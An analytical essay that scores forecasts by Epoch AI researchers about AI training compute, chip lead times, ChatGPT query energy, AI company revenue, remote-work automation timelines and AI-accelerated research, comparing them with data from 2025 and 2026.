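Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times the training compute of the one before. GPT-5 broke the pattern, which the September 2025 essay from Epoch AI attributes to the low cost of post-training, meaning reasoning training and everything else after pre-training. Companies had typically spent 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. With the new reasoning methods, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and it was far cheaper because the starting amount was so small. In the essay's example, which uses round numbers, a company could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training instead of $200 million and $2 million.

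That explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller model, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to a larger one. Gradient Updates attributes that choice to a lack of time. Large models are slow to run through practice problems, so each experiment takes longer, and OpenAI would also have needed more high-quality problems. It was under pressure to release soon, because Anthropic was ahead in coding and many people had been expecting GPT-5 since November 2023. Choosing a smaller model doesn't mean that OpenAI used less compute overall. Its spending on research compute, which includes experiments, was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

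Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* adds a shortage of chips to the explanation. Another hundredfold increase in training compute would have required about 1e27 FLOP. Josh You told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and would have needed about half of them for three months to do such a training run. The article is not independent support for Epoch's account, because its author had copy-edited the Epoch essay and relied on it heavily.

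The essay predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Post-training was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the training budget, and scaling it further would then take as much compute as scaling the whole training run. OpenAI was also about to receive many more chips.

The hardware used to train GPT-6 Astra is evidence for this forecast. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling the training run the company's first on more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said they were Grace Blackwell chips, which are about 2.5 times as fast as H100s. OpenAI also credits the model to "big bets across pre-training". If 100,000 such chips ran for three months at 40% of full speed, they would perform about 8e26 operations, well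 above Erdil's 3e26. But neither Brockman nor Huang said how long the run lasted or gave a FLOP figure, so the forecast remains unresolved. You's prediction to Transformer that nobody would complete a new pre-training run of 1e27 FLOP until 2027 is also unresolved.

### Whether longer lead times slowed the growth of compute

Earlier in September 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho predicted in another Epoch AI essay, *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, that growth in companies' total compute would slow. They noted that larger purchases take longer to carry out. A company can rent $30 million worth of chips almost at once, but buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year. A data center for $3 billion of compute takes one to two years, and $300 billion of compute requires new chip factories, which take four to five years. Edelman and Ho summarized this as one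 extra year for every tenfold increase. Investors unsure of their returns would also want to see what one round of spending earned before paying for the next, so longer lead times would mean slower growth.

Edelman and Ho applied the rule to OpenAI, which they thought had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. Reaching $1 trillion requires a 67-fold increase, or 1.8 factors of ten, which would take a little over five years at that pace. This gives their date of around 2030 without delays. One extra year per factor of ten would add only 1.8 years. They got 2035 by letting the delays accumulate, but they did not give the formula. In their closing caveat, they suggest that lead times might grow by four months "instead of 8 months" for each tenfold increase, but the eight-month figure contradicts the one year they used earlier. If the total delay shrinks in proportion, using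 eight months instead of a year would move the date from 2035 to about 2033.

Compute spending has since grown faster than 2.2-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that it was rising threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Edelman and Ho called their earlier figure growth in compute *stock*, but it is comparable because they calculated it in a footnote from OpenAI's compute spending, which was about $6 billion in mid-2024 and $13 billion a year later. The newer trends may cover a longer period, but OpenAI's plans for 2026 also point to an acceleration. Brockman testified that the company would spend $50 billion that year, three times as much as in 2025. Computing power grows faster than spending because chips also get better, and OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, by You's estimate.

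Construction has not slowed at the largest sites either. xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site doubled every seven months from August 2024, which is more than threefold growth a year. The prediction of a slowdown "soon" looks wrong so far, but it is too early to score the 2035 date.

Edelman and Ho may also have underestimated how early investors would commit. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt for data centers and chips that Anthropic would use. Anthropic had announced the program when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, and lenders committed much of the money before revenue surged. The lenders did want protection, and Broadcom agreed to cover losses on $30 billion of the $34.5 billion for chips, up to a limit. The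 lenders of the other $4.5 billion, who are last in line for repayment, charged 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. The money for the chips arrives in about 16 stages, as the equipment does. This resembles the step-by-step investment Edelman and Ho described, except that the lenders are not waiting to see whether each stage pays off.

You's May 2026 essay gives a different reason to expect a slowdown, and a later date for it. OpenAI and Anthropic had been growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Their combined share was 15–20% at the end of 2025, by You's estimate. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's supply triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. After that they can grow only as fast as the industry. To keep quadrupling, they would then need investment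 to more than double every year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. In You's view, that would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated the economy.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how many tokens the world's Blackwell chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with public weights. Reading a prompt is limited mainly by a chip's computing speed, while writing the answer is limited by how fast the chip can fetch data from memory. A model of both steps, fitted to 111 real test runs, gave between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens per second, with the lowest figure for very long prompts. Estimates of demand ranged from 200 million to 4 billion. Supply was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand roughly tenfold, so the article forecast a shortage soon, especially for coding agents, which use long prompts.

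There were already signs of a shortage. Anthropic had cut usage limits at busy hours, and You reported that the price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% in 2026. By November, Epoch AI had found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, faster than the essay assumed but well short of tenfold. It is still unclear how severe the shortage will become. It gives investors a reason to keep building, but it also makes each large training run cost more in lost sales.

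### The energy of a ChatGPT query

One of the newsletter's compute estimates got an unusually direct check. In *How much energy does ChatGPT use?*, from February 2025, Josh You estimated that a typical query to GPT-4o used about 0.3 watt-hours, a tenth of the widely repeated figure of 3 watt-hours. He assumed an answer of 500 tokens and a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token. At two operations per parameter, the answer requires 10^14 operations, which would take an H100 about one second at 10% of its full speed. With its share of the server and cooling, the chip would draw roughly 1,050 watts, and one second at that power is 0.29 watt-hours.

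In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that the average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours. In August, Google reported 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to its Gemini app. You's estimate was right, although Altman did not explain how OpenAI had calculated its number, and Google's figure is for a different product. Google did publish its method, which includes the energy used by idle machines and data center overhead as well as by the active chips.

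## Scoring the forecasts about revenue, automation and AGI timelines

In the early 2025 essay from Epoch AI, Erdil forecast that OpenAI's revenue would be about $12 billion for the year and $4.5 billion for the last quarter. His forecast for the last quarter comes to $18 billion annualized, more than the median forecast in AI Digest's survey for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined. That median was about half of the actual combined figure, $30.4 billion.

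OpenAI probably accounted for close to $20 billion of that total. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue as $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and its later growth rates imply about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. This puts Anthropic near $10 billion annualized around the end of 2025. xAI was much smaller. If OpenAI grew steadily from $5.5 billion annualized at the end of 2024 to $20 billion a year later, it took in about $11 billion over the year and $4.3 billion in the last quarter. On this estimate, both of Erdil's numbers were right.

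The survey's respondents started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. Epoch AI puts the companies' total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Even tripling the newer figure gives $19.2 billion, which is far too low because revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

Erdil's longer-range revenue forecasts were too low. In November 2023, Erdil predicted that leading AI companies might earn $30 billion to $100 billion a year in ten years' time. When Erdil and Barnett discussed this prediction on a podcast in March 2025, Erdil expected those revenues in 2028 or 2029. Fortune's figures imply that Anthropic took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 alone.

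### How Erdil arrived at 20 years

Erdil's best-known timeline was also based on revenue. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gave a median of about 20 years until full automation of remote work, when AI can do every job that a person can do from a computer at home. It gave a 30% chance of this happening within ten years.

Erdil first estimated how much revenue would correspond to that milestone. Workers receive about 60% of US GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's output, so multiplying by four gives about $30 trillion worldwide. Erdil lowered this to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs.

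Erdil then looked at how fast Nvidia's revenue was approaching that level. Nvidia publishes quarterly accounts, and because it sells to the whole industry, its revenue reflects more of the industry than any single AI company's does. Erdil estimated that at its past growth rate, Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven to eight years.

But Erdil expected growth to slow. Nvidia's annualized revenue had risen by about $20 billion every quarter since early 2023, which is linear rather than exponential growth. Internet companies' combined revenue had doubled every year in the 1990s, but after reaching $800 billion in 2000 it grew about ten times more slowly. Linear growth would put automation centuries away, which Erdil thought far too pessimistic. As a compromise, Erdil used a curve on which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

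Erdil also arrived at 20 years through a separate calculation about computing power. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, Erdil wrote, but only about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at the research that AI agents do. Erdil therefore expected AI to need, at first, at least as much computing power as the brains of the workers it replaced. At 10^15 FLOP per second each, all human brains together perform about 10^25. All of Nvidia's data center chips at the end of 2024 could perform 4 × 10^21, about 2,500 times less. If chips kept getting cheaper at the same rate, $10 trillion a year would buy 10^26 in 20 years' time, ten times the human total.

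### What has happened to the revenue trends

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, compared with $57.0 billion a year earlier. That is $463 billion annualized. Erdil's threshold of $20 trillion is 43 times as much, so revenue would have to double another 5.4 times to reach it.

| Assumption about Nvidia's revenue from here | Years to $20 trillion | Date |
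|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 103% a year | 5.3 | Early 2032 |
| Growth rate falls 30% with each doubling | About 14 | Around the end of 2040 |
| Rises each quarter by the same amount as in the last one | 62 | Late 2080s |

In the middle row, the next doubling takes a year and each later one takes 1/0.7 times as long as the one before. This may be a sharper slowdown than the curve Erdil drew. With seven doublings to go, roughly the number left in April 2025, the same calculation gives 26 years instead of 20.

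So far there has been no lasting slowdown. Nvidia's annualized revenue rose by $78 billion in the latest quarter, about four times the steady increase Erdil noted. The company is still on course for 2032 or 2033, as Erdil's estimate of seven to eight years implied. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the next quarter, which would be a rise of 12%, compared with 20% in the latest quarter.

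But Nvidia's sales reflect what companies pay to build computing capacity, which can outpace what customers pay for the work AI does. Anthropic's revenue is a closer measure of customer spending. It reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 12 times as much as a year earlier. Quarter-over-quarter growth, however, fell from about 144% to 47%, a much sharper slowdown than 30% per doubling. One quarter is not enough to establish a trend, but this is the pattern Erdil expected.

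Erdil also saw no reason for annual AI revenue per chip to rise dramatically before AI had automated most of the economy, and thought it might even fall by 2030. In April 2025 the world had a few million H100 equivalents and the AI industry earned perhaps tens of billions of dollars a year, or roughly $10,000 per H100 equivalent.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI still fitted that description. It had about $20 billion in annualized revenue and, by Epoch AI's estimate, 1.7 million H100 equivalents, which comes to about $12,000 per H100 equivalent. Anthropic has since moved away from it. Its revenue grew 12-fold in a year, while its compute spending rose about fourfold a year by Epoch AI's estimate, so its revenue per dollar of compute roughly tripled. Its revenue per H100 equivalent rose somewhat less, because newer chips offer more computing power per dollar. Erdil's claim is leaning wrong, at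 least for the fastest-growing company.

The $20 trillion threshold depends on the assumption that AI labor will cost about as much as the human labor it replaces. If competition pushes the price well below human wages, AI could do all remote work while the industry earns far less than $20 trillion. Full automation would then arrive earlier than the date extrapolated from revenue.

### A 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030

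Seven weeks before the multi-decade essay, Erdil had approached the question without using any economic trend. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argued that extrapolating from present abilities works badly for tasks that AI cannot yet do at all. For example, a list of AI's important abilities from 2016 did not include programming, mathematics or answering questions.

Erdil instead treated the human brain as proof of what is possible. AI companies could already match the brain's computing speed and the total computation it performs by the age of 30, and on most tasks they could also match the amount of data a person sees in a lifetime. They lacked an algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution produced that algorithm, and physical limits imply that it used less than 10^45 FLOP of useful computation to do so.

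AI developers had spent between 10^26 and 10^30 FLOP in total. Erdil assumed that the amount needed to find a good enough algorithm was equally likely to fall in any factor of ten between their spending so far and 10^45. Starting from 10^30, there are 15 factors of ten to cover. Erdil expected total spending to grow a thousandfold by the end of the decade, which covers three of them:

3 / 15 = 20%

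Halving this to allow for errors in the model gives 10%. Starting from 10^26 would give 3/19, or about 8% after halving. Erdil nevertheless called 10% a low estimate, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more training compute, which evolution could not do as easily.

The weakest step is the assumption that every factor of ten is equally likely. Evolution did not select for office work, and researchers can copy ideas from the brain and from one another. Either fact would shift probability toward the low end of the range and raise the chance of success by 2030. On the other hand, the calculation treats all AI spending as part of the search for a better algorithm, when much of it goes to training and running models with known methods.

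The probabilities in the two essays are consistent. Human-level AI and AI that can do all remote work are similar milestones, and 10% by 2030, 30% by 2035 and 50% by 2045 would be a reasonable set of forecasts for a single event. In the podcast, Erdil gave about a 15% chance of AI on a par with the human brain by the end of the decade, which is also consistent with these forecasts.

The methods are harder to reconcile. In March Erdil warned against extrapolating from what AI can do now, and in April built a timeline mainly by extrapolating revenue. Erdil could reply that revenue measures AI's overall usefulness, so its trend can include abilities that no benchmark covers yet. But revenue in 2025 came entirely from tasks that AI could already do. If an important new ability appears suddenly, as Erdil predicted in March, there will be little sign of it in revenue beforehand.

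### When US growth will pass 5%

In the March 2025 podcast, Erdil and Barnett, who considered themselves near opposite ends of opinion at Epoch, discussed when economic growth would exceed 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. Erdil's median forecast was about 35 years, and Barnett's was 10 to 15.

Barnett extrapolated from how quickly AI had mastered different kinds of ability: game playing in the late 2010s, language in the early 2020s and mathematical reasoning in the mid-2020s. If only three or four such areas remained, AI would master them in 10 to 15 years at the same pace. Barnett thought that keeping track of a long task was the most valuable missing ability and that AI might acquire it within a few years.

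Erdil replied that those three advances had taken nine orders of magnitude of training compute, while only about three more were likely by 2030. Erdil also doubted that the list of missing abilities was so short, since each advance had exposed new weaknesses. In one example, a model can pay $1 to open any of ten files, one of which holds a password worth $3. Finding the password costs about $5 on average, so the best choice is to open none, but models usually started opening files anyway. Erdil saw no clear trend in this kind of common sense and said that steady improvement at unfamiliar Pokémon games would be more persuasive than higher revenue.

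Growth figures for 2026 can't resolve a disagreement about the 2030s and beyond. Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) that part of the upward revision to that figure reflected business investment in the AI build-out. Building data centers raises GDP even if AI does no useful work in them. One quarter's growth, expressed as an annual rate, is also very different from two full years of growth above 5%.

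Productivity is a better guide to whether AI is replacing or speeding up labor. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026), output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. The average from 1988 to 2022 was about 1.9%, so there is no sign yet of the kind of change Erdil and Barnett discussed, and neither of them expected one this early.

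Erdil also made a nearer-term forecast, that AI would leave the economy about 5% larger in 2030 than it would otherwise have been. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whose method Erdil criticized in the March essay, estimated a much smaller gain of 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu took the 20% of work that language models could affect, assumed that automation would be profitable for 23% of it, and multiplied the resulting 4.6% by the savings on each task. Erdil objected that this leaves out everything AI will become able to do in the meantime. Nobody can observe what the 2030 economy would have been without AI, so any score for Erdil's 5% will depend on an economic model.

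### Whether AI's value will come from research

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett argued that broad automation would produce most of AI's economic value. They were disputing the view of AI company leaders such as Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis that AI will matter mainly by speeding up science.

They estimate that private R&D added about 0.2 percentage points a year to US productivity growth between 1988 and 2022, and that public research added about the same. Together, these made up roughly 20% of the 1.9-point total growth in output per hour. Investment in equipment and buildings accounted for about half. American companies also spend about 20 times as much on labor in general as on labor for R&D. By this reasoning, AI would create the most value by automating ordinary work.

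Erdil and Barnett argued that automating research completely would not be much easier than automating other jobs. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, but for only one of the five most important. They expected AI to have taken over many routine jobs by the time it could do the other tasks, such as handling samples and running laboratory equipment.

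An obvious objection is that the 20% figure describes a world in which researchers are scarce, so it doesn't show what would happen if AI made them a thousand times more plentiful. Erdil and Barnett partly accept this, since they say a technology used only to automate R&D could add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. They also consider whether the statistics may understate the contribution of research because its benefits spread to other companies. They reply that even if research caused all the growth that labor and capital don't explain, a given percentage increase in research spending would raise output only half as much as the same percentage increase in labor.

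The claim about value is still unresolved. The evidence partly counts against the claim about order, because by late 2026 AI was speeding up research at a leading AI company while national productivity growth was still ordinary. This does not refute the prediction, which concerned *full* automation of research, but Erdil and Barnett had also said that automating parts of research brought only marginal gains.

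### The chance of a tenfold acceleration

AI research is a special case because faster progress could produce better AI researchers, which would speed up progress again. In the multi-decade essay, Erdil gave about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithmic progress would run ten times as fast for at least a few months without compute stocks more than doubling. At fourfold growth a year, compute takes six months to double, so ordinary growth would usually meet the compute condition.

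Erdil thought the acceleration was unlikely because research needs experiments as well as ideas. If compute for experiments is scarce, adding AI researchers soon stops helping. How soon depends on how easily researchers and compute can replace each other, and nobody had a good estimate of this for AI research. In US manufacturing, labor and capital replace each other poorly enough that a similar feedback loop would die out before efficiency improved tenfold.

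AI was still poor at independent research in the autumn of 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch test that asked models to invent a new training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time. Sol's method achieved at most 15% of the published technique's gains in a comparable training time, and seems to have relied on existing techniques. Fable 5's method did not help. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score.

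Fable 5 also failed to match the paper's result when the researchers gave it the text, which suggests that it had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. But the test covers only one paper, and Owen and Bye stress that newer models score far better than those of a year ago.

AI can be much more useful as an assistant than on its own. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes METR's 11-week study of Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

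A doubling in overall progress could mean a larger increase in algorithms' contribution. If algorithms supplied half of past progress and compute's contribution has stayed the same, algorithms' contribution has tripled, which is still well short of tenfold. But Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop a further acceleration, which bears directly on Erdil's reasoning.

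The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, changed its forecasts sharply within days of METR's report. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had shortened their timelines only slightly (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). In the project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company, so their forecast should count as little additional support for METR's conclusion.

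Erdil's 10% estimate can't be scored yet, but it now looks low. Research at one company has probably sped up in the decade's first two years, and more than eight years remain. Epoch's test gives good reason to doubt that AI research is already fully automated, but less reason to doubt that it will be by 2035.

### Erdil's position in November 2026

Erdil has also become less sceptical. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) is a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Erdil, who by then worked at Google DeepMind. Erdil put the chance of a software-only singularity in the next three years at 10–20%, and described it as something like ten years of progress in six months. In the April 2025 forecast, the chance of a tenfold acceleration was 10% over an entire decade. Spread evenly, that is about 1% a year. The newer estimate is roughly 3% to 7%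 a year, for an acceleration that is if anything more extreme.

According to Patel's summary of their disagreement, Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives over 50%. If it doesn't happen, Erdil's Brier score will be about 0.04 and Kokotajlo's above 0.25. If it does, Erdil's will be about 0.64 and Kokotajlo's below 0.25.

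Erdil's median dates have moved in the same direction.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Median wait | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI can do any job that can be done remotely | 40 years | 2063 |
| March 2025 | The same | 30 years | 2055 |
| April 2025 | Full automation of remote work | 20 years | 2045 |
| November 2026 | "Full automation" | About 13 years | 2040 |

The forecast changed fastest between March and April 2025, and Erdil did not explain the change in the April essay. The size of the latest change depends on the meaning of "full automation", which Patel does not define. If it covers only remote work, the date moved forward by five years. If it includes physical work, which Erdil expects AI to master later, the change is larger. Applying Erdil's 30% slowdown to Nvidia's latest revenue also gives 2040, but Patel does not say how Erdil arrived at that date.

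Erdil also made predictions for 2027 that will be much easier to check. Erdil expects that by then AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.
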